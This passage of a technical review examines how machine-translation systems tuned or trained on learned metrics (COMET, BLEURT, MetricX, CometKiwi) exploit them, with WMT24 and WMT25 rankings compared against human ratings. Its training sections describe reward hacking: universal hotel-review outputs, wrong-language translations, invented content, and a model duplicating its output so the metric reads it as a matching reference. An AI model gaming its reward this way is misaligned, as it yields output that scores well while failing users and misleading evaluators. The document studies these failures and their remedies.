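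Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured this spillover. They drew 256 English–German candidates from a small translation model and selected with one metric at a time, using CometKiwi only as a check. The CometKiwi score rose by 4.9 points when they selected with COMET, 1.2 with BLEURT and 0.6 with chrF. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether COMET picks better translations or CometKiwi shares more of its errors. They also averaged the standardised scores of all the metrics not used for selection. COMET decoding scored highest, but that average includes CometKiwi.

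WMT's metric competitions may also give metrics a shared bias. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that the standard WMT meta-evaluation favours adequacy (keeping the source's meaning) over fluency, so metrics that do the same rank higher. Metrics tuned to rank well there pick up this bias, whatever network they use.

Researchers have also identified particular errors that cross families:

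- **Wrong language.** *In the Blind* combined the ranks of MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL to choose among machine translations of 3,277 documents. A language identifier flagged 154 of the choices, about 145 of them correctly. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. xCOMET missed the problem too. The three metrics' scores had correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 over the whole pool, but this agreement came from separating broken translations from usable ones.
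- **Length.** *Penalizing Length* (2025) found a bias against longer texts, even error-free ones, both in MetricX-24 QE and in a language model fine-tuned to mark errors. Selection with either would favour shorter candidates, and the other would confirm the choice.
- **References in another language.** Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, kept translations fixed and damaged the references. When they replaced a reference with one in an unrelated language, the score rose on 12% of segments for xCOMET and 14% for MetricX, but practically never for chrF.

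Kim and colleagues report that swapping names in the reference produced misleading scores from every reference-based metric they tested. That result is harder to accept because chrF supposedly rose by 43 points on average, far more than a few changed names could cause. The altered references probably differed in other ways as well.

Related metrics can also outweigh the rest in an ensemble like that of Kovacs and colleagues. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* averaged three trained metrics and two language-model judges with equal weights. For English–Egyptian Arabic, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both judges scored it below, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall. The organisers acknowledged that learned metrics are highly correlated and that some participants had used the judges' own scoring method as a reward.

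### What a fall in chrF means

A fall in chrF may be the clearest warning of exploitation, because chrF shares the least with learned metrics. But it may also mean only that the wording moved away from the reference, as with the fall in BLEU in the 2021 BLEURT experiment. In data from Kim and colleagues, for example, 288 English–German segments had a human translation in which raters found no error. These translations averaged only about 54 out of 100 on chrF when compared with another human translation.

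The baseline also matters because greedy decoding tends to produce conventional wording, which overlaps more with a reference than sampled wording does. Soetedjo and colleagues took their baseline from sampled translations, and COMET decoding raised chrF by 0.5 and lowered BLEU by 0.5. In the Tower experiment, increasing the pool from 20 to 50 candidates raised chrF under COMET decoding from 39.75 to 40.35. If exploitation of COMET were the main cause of the fall in chrF, more candidates should have made it worse. Freer wording therefore probably explains some of the 3.5-point loss, although nobody collected the human ratings that would show how much.

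In other cases a fall in chrF reflects a real problem, as it did for the Icelandic translations with foreign words mixed in. A fall is therefore a reason to read the translations, starting with the segments where the two metrics diverged, and to check their language, numbers and names. A rise is more informative. Data filtered with CometKiwi raised chrF in all four translation directions, and errors shared by the two metrics are unlikely to explain that.

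### Correcting the compromised metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human ratings. It estimates what the compromised metric would have said about a translation if nobody had optimised for it. For COMET, it works as follows:

1. Choose a system that did not use COMET to select its output, and collect its translations of the test set. The main experiment used Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
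2. Score every translation with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. For each language pair, fit a model that predicts the COMET score from the other four. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Score the translations of all the systems under comparison with the four other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.
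5. Average the predictions for each system and rank the systems.

Suppose COMET gives a translation 0.92, but its scores on other metrics are typical of translations that COMET rates at 0.86. The correction replaces 0.92 with 0.86.

Pombal and colleagues tested this on 11 language pairs from WMT24, where Tower-v2 with COMET decoding had come first for every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human ranking. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy against human ratings for pairs of systems that include Tower. The last column covers only Tower's comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

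| Score used for ranking | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET-22, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

The correction made almost no difference overall and a small difference among strong systems. It ranked first or tied for first in five language pairs, but for English–Ukrainian it lowered accuracy from 0.81 to 0.72. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656, though Pombal and colleagues found that combination by trying several on the same test data.

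The other rows cast more doubt on the usual safeguard of checking with a different metric. Replacing COMET with another learned metric made the ranking slightly less accurate, even though COMET had selected Tower's translations. chrF, the most independent of the alternatives, was by far the least accurate. So a developer choosing a second metric has to trade independence against accuracy.

MINTADJUST also requires the evaluator to know which metric a system used, and developers do not always disclose this. It assumes that the relation between COMET and the other metrics on unaffected translations also holds for the affected system, and that optimisation has distorted the other metrics less than COMET. Pombal and colleagues concede that the other metrics are biased too, and hope that using many of them dilutes the bias. Errors common to all the learned metrics would still affect the prediction.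 The system used for fitting, Tower-v2, may itself have been biased, since its developers had filtered its training data with metrics. Fitting on its greedy output can correct for bias from decoding, but not for any bias from the training data.

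## Training experiments: using the metric as a loss or reward

Training against a metric changes what the model produces, unlike reranking and MBR decoding. If the metric scores translations containing a certain error too highly, that error can start out rare and end up in most of the output.

### Two training objectives

Minimum risk training (MRT) is the older of the two main methods. For a source text x, it takes a set C of candidate translations and gives each candidate y a loss Δ(y), for instance 1 minus its metric score. The risk is the expected loss:

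$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in C} \tilde P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y), \qquad \tilde P_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in C} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, P<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives a translation, and the constant α controls how strongly the weighting favors more probable candidates. Training adjusts θ to lower the risk over many source texts, which raises the probability of candidates whose loss is below the weighted average and lowers the probability of the others.

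Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the 2026 studies use, samples a group of G translations of one source text and gives each a reward r<sub>k</sub>. It then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result A<sub>k</sub> is called the advantage. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, by maximising

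$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_k A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where ρ<sub>k</sub> is the translation's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping removes the incentive to move a probability by more than a fraction ε (often 20%) in one step, and the last term penalises distance from the starting model.

In this example, a model samples four translations of the Italian sentence about the 18:40 train from platform 3, and the rewards are invented. The first translation has the wrong platform number, but the metric gives it a high score for its phrasing and does not detect the error.

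| Translation | Reward | Advantage | Reward if the metric caught the error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at 18:40 from platform 8. | 86 | +1.57 | 60 | −1.49 |
| The train leaves from platform 3 at 18:40. | 76 | +0.14 | 76 | +1.31 |
| The train departs at 18:40 out of platform 3. | 70 | −0.71 | 70 | +0.26 |
| The train it parts at 18:40 of the track 3. | 68 | −1.00 | 68 | −0.09 |

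The update increases the probability of the wrong translation by far the most. Its high score also raises the group's average, so the third translation, which is correct, becomes less probable. If the metric had penalized the error, both correct translations would have become more probable.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 75.11, 75.01, 74.95 and 74.93 give exactly the same advantages as the first column of rewards. A difference of a tenth of a point, which may be pure noise in the metric, therefore affects training as much as a difference of ten points.

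### Early gains and doubts

Before learned metrics, the reward was usually BLEU, and it was unclear whether training on it helped much. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen et al., 2020) cast doubt on whether the models were learning from the reward at all. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) disputed this.

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, suspected that BLEU was at fault and replaced it with BLEURT. They found that MRT needed too much memory with two large networks, so they used a simpler loss. It uses the candidates with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores among ten from beam search, and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one by a margin that grows with the difference in their scores.

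BLEURT rose in all four language pairs, by 11% for Romanian–English and 80% for Russian–English. BLEU fell in three of them, including a drop from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese–English. Shu and colleagues then asked crowd workers to compare translations in three of the four pairs, with 50 comparisons per pair and three workers on each. The workers judged mainly against a reference translation, since reading the source was optional.

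| Trained on BLEURT, compared with the original model | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Fluency | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Coverage (nothing left out) | 23% | 60% | 17% |

The experiment by Shu and colleagues shows that BLEURT can rise by a large margin without an obvious collapse in quality, at least when translating into English. The table does not clearly support their conclusion that training on BLEURT brings meaningful improvement. The lead in coverage amounts to about nine translations in 150, which could be chance, and for Japanese–English the workers preferred the original model on adequacy slightly more often. The model trained on a smoothed version of BLEU did better on adequacy against the original, with 26% wins and 16% losses.

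### Universal translations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the collapse in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They first trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, then continued training them with MRT, using 12 beam search candidates per sentence and one metric at a time. Besides BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, they tried BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and UniTE, a learned metric built on the same language model as COMET.

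The table shows how much the scores had changed for English–German when the optimised metric reached its peak. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score turned negative.

| Metric used for training | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
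| UniTE (source and reference) | +22% | −39% | −15% | −2% | −4% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

The model trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced one of two versions of the same German hotel review, differing only in a capital letter. The review praises the location and the obliging staff, and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). BLEURT gave the review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The real translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro described earlier averaged 0.77. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation, because it scores well whatever the reference. The hub text for COMET has the same effect, but this one emerged from training without anyone searching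 for it.

The German–English model trained on BARTScore translated hundreds of sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated up to about twenty times. With another variant of BARTScore, which measures how probable the reference is given the translation, the model learned a universal suffix, a string it could append to a correct translation without lowering the score.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same wording, so the translation model can easily produce such sentences for any source. To explain why BLEURT gives these sentences high scores, Yan and colleagues point to its own training, which included artificial examples derived from translation corpora and may have led it to score the same frequent sentences highly. BARTScore's weakness seems to come from its design, since a metric based on probability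 gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. Both accounts are plausible, but neither was tested by removing the reviews and retraining.

Training with BLEURT collapsed for English–German and English–Chinese, but for translation into English the other metrics stayed stable or rose. That may be why Shu and colleagues, who translated only into English, saw no universal translations. The collapse is also evidence against the doubt raised by Choshen and colleagues. Models that started from the same point produced hotel reviews when trained with one metric and kept translating when trained with another, so the reward clearly shaped what they learned.

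Yan and colleagues propose two remedies. One mixes the risk with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting the reference word by word:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, training on BLEURT no longer lowered the other metrics' scores. The other remedy, training on two metrics together, removed the repeated sentences both when BLEURT was paired with BERTScore and when it was paired with COMET. Pairing it with COMET also raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Repetition was measured by the entropy of the output, which is highest when every sentence is different. The references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, and so did the output of both combinations. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally frequent sentences.

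The study used no human raters. A hotel review is clearly wrong as a translation of a news text, but raters would have helped in judging the less extreme results in the table. Yan and colleagues suggest that COMET and UniTE may be more robust, since training on them changed other metrics smoothly. But a 39% fall in BLEU is a lot to attribute to freer wording, and only human raters could have determined how much of it reflected worse translation.

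### Quality estimation as a reward

All of these metrics except one form of BARTScore compare the output with a reference. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, trained on QE metrics instead. Their method, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), is close to repeated reranking:

1. Draw 1,024 source texts and sample eight translations of each.
2. Keep the translation of each text that the QE metric scores highest.
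3. Fine-tune the model on these winners, then start again with the updated model.

Choosing the best of eight translations applies only mild optimization pressure, but the effect builds up over 10 rounds for LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and 20 for NLLB-200-1.3B, a 200-language translation model. He et al. used three QE metrics, including two predecessors of CometKiwi, and trained on well-resourced languages (English with German and Chinese) and less-resourced ones (Ukrainian with English and Czech).

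With one of the COMET metrics as the reward, they plotted the reward and the BLEURT score during training for each combination of model and language group. The reward rose in all four. BLEURT rose throughout in one, rose and then fell in two, and in the worst case fell from the start. Nobody rated this output, but for the worst case the other scores leave little doubt that it was overoptimisation. These are NLLB's averages over the four less-resourced directions:

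| Model | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the reward | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| After RAFT | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| After RAFT with penalties | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |

COMET-22 scores improved while chrF scores nearly halved. When He and colleagues read the translations, they found that many were in the wrong language. This is an especially misleading case of metric interference because neither the reward nor COMET-22 detected the error, even though COMET-22 uses a reference and the reward did not.

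For example, the correct translation of a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky received a reward of 2.84. A German version received 4.58, and one with five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone", received 5.60. If either of these wrong translations is among the eight candidates, it becomes the training example for that heading, and the model learns from the error. Wrong-length and wrong-language translations were rare in the early and middle phases of training, then surged. A developer who checked the output halfway through might have found nothing wrong.

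He and colleagues therefore added a rule that a candidate cannot win if a language identifier reports the wrong language or if the ratio of the translation's length to the source's falls outside a set range. BLEURT then rose in all four plots, while the reward grew more slowly than before and fell in one of them. The length rule is strict because the range covers only the most frequent half of the length ratios in the training data. Many good human translations would fail it, but this matters less when there are seven other candidates to choose from.

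He and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not detect invented content of normal length and that language identifiers are unreliable for languages with little data. With UniTE as the reward, NLLB's average BLEURT on the well-resourced languages fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rule and to 60.5 with it, perhaps because of errors that the rule doesn't cover. They also tried MRT with a QE reward, but training overoptimised the reward without the penalties and failed to converge stably with them.

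Professional translators compared translations between English and Chinese from the LLaMA model before reward training and after reward training with penalties. They rated the trained model better or equal in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English, so they preferred the original model in only 7.5% and 12.7% of cases. This is good evidence that a QE reward can improve translation. It does not show whether the penalties helped, because the translators never saw output from the model trained without them, and the automatic scores suggest that this model also improved on the same languages.

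### WALAR and the holes in MetricX

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, applied the same approach to about a hundred languages. They trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight samples per source text and MetricX-24 in its QE mode as the reward. The training data was 254,000 news sentences, without translations, across 1,016 translation directions.

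Training on MetricX alone produced several kinds of failure:

- **Wrong language.** The model translated into a language that it presumably found easier. MetricX gave an Italian translation of a French sentence −0.35, close to the perfect score of 0, although the prompt had asked for German.
- **No translation.** The model paraphrased the source in its own language. One English paraphrase, offered as Chinese, received −0.66.
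- **Added or missing content.** A Spanish translation of a sentence about drug-resistant tuberculosis went on to discuss antibiotics that the source never mentions.
- **Self-made references.** The model wrote its translation twice. MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference and receives all its input as one string, so it apparently read the second copy as a reference that matched perfectly. A model with half a billion parameters did this in every case, while the larger ones did not.

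The last failure would be hard to find with a challenge set because it comes from exploiting how the metric's input is assembled, which has nothing to do with language.

WALAR, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, adds two checks to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F_1(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

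MetricX here runs from −25 to 0. F<sub>1</sub> measures word alignment, the extent to which the words of the source and the translation correspond. A multilingual language model turns each word into a vector, and two words count as aligned if each is sufficiently similar to the other. With |WA| aligned pairs, m source words and n words in the translation,

$$P = \frac{|WA|}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{|WA|}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

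Suppose nine of ten source words align with nine of the ten words in the translation. Both P and R are 0.9, and the alignment is worth 18 points. If the model appends five words with no counterpart, P drops to 0.6, F<sub>1</sub> to 0.72 and the alignment to 14.4 points. The longer version ranks higher only if its MetricX score is more than 3.6 points better.

A model can also exploit word alignment by copying words from the source, because a copied word aligns perfectly with itself. Liu and colleagues prevent this by using a tool to find and mask stretches of text in another language before computing the alignment.

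The fixed −25 for wrong-language output also affects the advantages in GRPO. Suppose three acceptable translations have rewards of 13, 12 and 11, and a fourth is in the wrong language. The advantages are +0.64, +0.58, +0.51 and −1.73, so the model learns to use the right language but almost nothing about which of the three is best. Without the fourth translation, the advantages would be +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The penalty therefore dominates early training and has less effect as wrong-language output becomes rare.

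Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on LLaMAX3-8B, a model trained for over 100 languages. The scores are averages over 1,414 translation directions. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces from a fixed multilingual tokeniser. In the xCOMET column, any output in the wrong language receives the lowest possible score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
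|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| WALAR | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check fixed the most visible failure, but the model still added content, and its spBLEU stayed below the original model's. xCOMET nevertheless scored this version slightly above full WALAR. On separate validation data, increasing the weight on word alignment from 0 to 20 raised spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but made MetricX and xCOMET scores slightly worse. Choosing the weight by MetricX would therefore have meant leaving word alignment out. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose the weight of 20 because they suspected that the neural metrics' scores were inflated.

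Most of the evidence for WALAR's success comes from automatic evaluation. With Gemini 3 Flash as a reference-based judge, LLaMAX's average score rose from 57 to 67. The language identifier that assigns the −25 penalty in training also decides which outputs count as wrong in the evaluation, so the evaluation would miss any systematic errors the identifier makes. LLaMAX also started from a weak baseline. Even after training, it only equals the much smaller NLLB-200-1.3B on xCOMET (71.2) and is well behind that model's spBLEU of 24.3.

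Human evaluators compared LLaMAX before and after WALAR training in two translation directions. They preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24% for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, and in 51% and 10% for English–Kannada. The rest were ties. These judgments support Liu and colleagues' claim that WALAR improves a model, but the evidence for what each check contributes comes from metrics and from counts of wrong-language output and length. Those counts are convincing enough for the language check.

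### Two metrics in one reward

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used no penalties at all. Their reward is the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, a model that turns sentences from many languages into vectors that lie close together when the meanings match:

$$r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LaBSE}(x,y) + \text{CometKiwi}(x,y)\big)$$

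LaBSE is included to catch fluent translations whose meaning differs from the source's. The two scores had a correlation of 0.53 on 5,060 translations, so each provides some information that the other doesn't. However, LaBSE gives an untranslated copy of the source the highest possible similarity, because the copy and the source have the same vector.

Training with GRPO avoided this problem. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained NLLB models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters to translate from English into 13 languages, using about 1,000 source sentences for each language. chrF++ rose for every language, by between 0.1 points (Yoruba) and 5.0 points (Traditional Chinese) with the larger model. They updated only a small set of added parameters for about 3,000 steps, which limited how much the model could change. That may also be why the KL penalty made no difference. For Basque, the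 best chrF++ stayed between 51.0 and 51.2 whether the penalty's weight, β, was zero or 0.05.

In a separate, longer run of 10,000 steps on English news sentences, the smaller model's chrF++ for Tibetan fell below 2 out of 100, whereas it had gained 3 points in the short run. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation. As training proceeded, all the samples in a group received almost the same reward, and GRPO amplified the tiny remaining differences into large updates until the output degenerated. They recommend stopping early based on a held-out set, which requires a trustworthy score for that set.

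The other failure is Arabic, which gained only 0.1 points with the smaller model. The paper attributes this to a strong starting model and to CometKiwi, which handles Arabic word formation poorly. With the larger model, Arabic gained 0.7 points, more than Japanese, Belarusian or Yoruba, so it may be less of a special case than the paper suggests. The paper also reports that gains are largest where the starting model is weakest, but this pattern comes mainly from Traditional Chinese. Across the other 12 languages, the correlation between starting score and gain is +0.67, so languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more.

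Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages without knowing which model had produced them. For Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 68% of pairs and the original model's in 8%. NLLB is known to confuse Traditional with Simplified Chinese, so part of this preference may come from the trained model using the right script. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, they showed no significant preference, although chrF++ had risen by 2 points for Bengali. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues argue that people can't perceive such small gains. The test was also too small to detect them, since even a 30–20 split among 50 pairs would not be significant.

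*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines CometKiwi with a very different kind of metric, chrF++ (or BLEU for English and Chinese), so it needs references, unlike the QE-only methods. The model translates a text and then edits its draft. For each source text, it samples eight drafts and eight edits of each draft. An edit's reward is the sum of its two metric scores, and a draft's reward is the average reward of its eight edits.

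An example from the training data shows why mixing chrF++ and CometKiwi helps. A Finnish draft about someone's worry over food waste scored 0.40 on chrF++ and 0.88 on CometKiwi. After an edit replaced one word with a misspelled form of the wrong word, chrF++ stayed at 0.40, but CometKiwi fell to 0.48. chrF++ should in turn discourage universal translations and wrong-language output, because they share almost nothing with the reference.

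PEGRL has two further safeguards. An output that exceeds the length limit, usually because the model has started to repeat itself, gets a reward of −1. To keep the model from learning to copy drafts, an edit that leaves the draft unchanged gets zero if the draft's estimated quality is below 0.95. Even GPT-5.2 averages only 0.87 on CometKiwi for English–Finnish, so the rule as written gives no reward for leaving nearly any draft unchanged, including good ones. The main ablations vary how the model samples drafts and edits and how much weight each stage gets, so they do not measure what either safeguard contributes.

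Against an earlier GRPO method trained on the same reward without the editing stage, PEGRL's 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on all metrics for English–Finnish and English–Turkish. Shen and colleagues also note that it matches DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, on CometKiwi for English–Turkish:

| English–Turkish, WMT24 | CometKiwi | xCOMET | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGRL, 8 billion parameters | 68.1 | 73.5 | 48.0 |
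| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1 | 77.8 | 56.2 |

PEGRL and DeepSeek tie on CometKiwi, but DeepSeek is clearly ahead on the other two metrics. PEGRL had trained on CometKiwi and DeepSeek presumably had not, so one would expect this result if PEGRL learned some Turkish and also learned to produce translations that CometKiwi scores highly.

No human evaluation supports these results. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared PEGRL with the earlier method on 998 texts per direction. Both rated PEGRL better more often in all four directions. GPT-5.2's count for English–Finnish was 627 to 361, but Gemini's for Chinese–English was only 459 to 453. Both systems had trained on CometKiwi, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far either had exploited it.

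### Credit for single words

All these methods give every word of a translation the same credit, so "platform 8" in the worked example was treated the same as the rest of its sentence. Error-span metrics could in principle direct the penalty at the faulty words. According to Liu and colleagues, Ramos and colleagues (2025) used xCOMET for this and found it more beneficial than a single reward per sentence.

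In *From Error Detection to Credit Assignment*, a WMT26 paper listed by Machine Translate, Zi Chen Koo asks whether xCOMET's error spans provide useful credit when training a model to translate from Chinese into Malay, a less studied language pair. The answer depends largely on how often the spans are correct. On the highly rated WMT25 documents discussed earlier, only about a fifth of xCOMET's spans fell on an error that people had marked. If the spans were no more accurate during training, most penalties would fall on words that human raters had accepted, and the model would learn to avoid good wording along with the errors. The proportion should be higher for a weaker model, whose output contains more errors, so span-level credit may become less reliable as the model improves.

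## Shared tasks and model reports: metric rankings against human rankings

Each year, WMT's main competition scores translation systems with metrics and has people rate many of the same translations. Some teams tune their systems on metrics and others don't, so the competition is also an unplanned test of whether tuning exploits the metrics. If it does, tuned systems should rank higher by metric than by human rating. The systems also differ in size, training data and base model, so a tuned system that ranks below Gemini may just be smaller. But size and data should affect both rankings in much the same way, so the difference between a system's two ranks is more informative than either rank alone.

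### WMT24: one tuned system on top

The 2024 organisers built an automatic ranking, AutoRank, from MetricX-23 and CometKiwi. They rescaled each metric's scores so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems, then averaged the two scores. Unbabel-Tower70B, which used COMET decoding and on which Pombal and colleagues tested their correction, came first in this ranking in all 11 language pairs.

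The table uses results from *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). Each cell gives a system's position by AutoRank, then by human score, counting only the machine systems that people rated. Systems with equal scores share a position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 are general-purpose models that the organisers prompted to translate.

| Language pair | Tower-70B (tuned) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
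|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 5 → 7 |
| English–Chinese | 1 → 1 | 2 → 6 | 6 → 1 |
| English–Czech | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 5 → 6 |
| English–German | 1 → 3 | 6 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| English–Hindi | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 6 → 6 |
| English–Icelandic | 1 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| English–Japanese | 1 → 6 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 3 |
| English–Russian | 1 → 3 | 4 → 2 | 6 → 6 |
| English–Spanish | 1 → 5 | 4 → 6 | 2 → 2 |
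| English–Ukrainian | 1 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 6 → 6 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 → 2 |

AutoRank put Tower ahead of Claude in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did so in only five. Kocmi and colleagues think this probably happened because Tower's MBR decoding and the automatic ranking both relied on COMET metrics. Some of the drop could be chance, since a system in first place can only fall, but chance is unlikely to have put the same system first 11 times. The metrics overrated Tower, though it was still the best system that any team entered.

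### WMT25: tuning becomes common

A year later, 11 of the 36 teams reported MBR decoding: Algharb, AMI, CommandA-WMT, In2x, Laniqo, NTTSU, SalamandraTA, SH, Systran, Wenyiil and Yolu. Five of these (Algharb, AMI, Laniqo, Systran and Wenyiil) also used QE, as did four other teams (Kaze-MT, KYUoM, RuZH-Eole and SRPOL). Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Tencent's Hunyuan, used metrics in training instead. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was trained with GRPO on two rewards: xCOMET-XXL and the language model DeepSeek-V3, prompted as a judge with GEMBA.

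The organisers had expanded AutoRank to five metrics: CometKiwi-XL, MetricX-24, xCOMET-XL, and GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges. They put a system's average score x<sub>s</sub> on each metric onto a common scale with

$$z_s = \frac{x_s - \text{median}(x)}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{25\%}}$$

where x<sub>25%</sub> is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. They then averaged z over the metrics and converted the result to a scale on which 1 is best. The formula keeps one terrible system from squeezing all the others together, but it cannot remove an error that several metrics share. Shy's reward included a larger version of one AutoRank metric and the same kind of judge as two others.

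*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that its results "may exhibit a bias toward systems that employ re-ranking techniques". The human ratings let us test this. The next table has the same format as the last one, with three tuned systems followed by three general-purpose models. A dash means people did not rate the system for that pair.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | CommandA-WMT | Algharb | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
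|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–German | 1 → 5 | 2 → 8 | 19 → 12 | 4 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 7 → 3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1 → 3 | 3 → 8 | 14 → 13 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 6 → 6 |
| English–Chinese | 1 → 2 | 10 → 11 | 4 → 1 | 2 → 9 | 5 → 7 | 12 → 3 |
| English–Czech | 1 → 2 | 3 → 4 | 9 → 10 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 6 | 15 → 8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 → 12 | 5 → 8 | 3 → 12 | 8 → 3 | 10 → 1 | 13 → 5 |
| English–Estonian | 1 → 5 | 12 → 11 | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 3 | 14 → 9 |
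| English–Icelandic | 1 → 4 | 10 → 14 | – | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 7 → 7 |
| English–Italian | 1 → 4 | 2 → 5 | – | 3 → 1 | 4 → 3 | 11 → 8 |
| English–Japanese | 1 → 7 | 8 → 6 | 7 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 4 → 5 | 12 → 8 |
| English–Korean | 1 → 1 | 3 → 7 | 6 → 9 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 8 → 4 |
| English–Russian | 1 → 2 | 2 → 8 | 8 → 7 | 3 → 1 | 9 → 4 | 12 → 5 |
| English–Serbian | 1 → 3 | 8 → 11 | – | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 7 → 5 |
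| English–Ukrainian | 1 → 4 | 5 → 8 | 6 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 6 | 12 → 11 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1 → 4 | 8 → 7 | 5 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 6 → 5 | 10 → 3 |

The table leaves out Bhojpuri and Maasai, for which the organisers used only chrF++ because nobody had shown the other metrics to be reliable. In Bhojpuri, chrF++ ranked Shy 17th of the 18 rated systems and the raters ranked it last, so chrF++ did not substantially overrate it. In Maasai, even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100.

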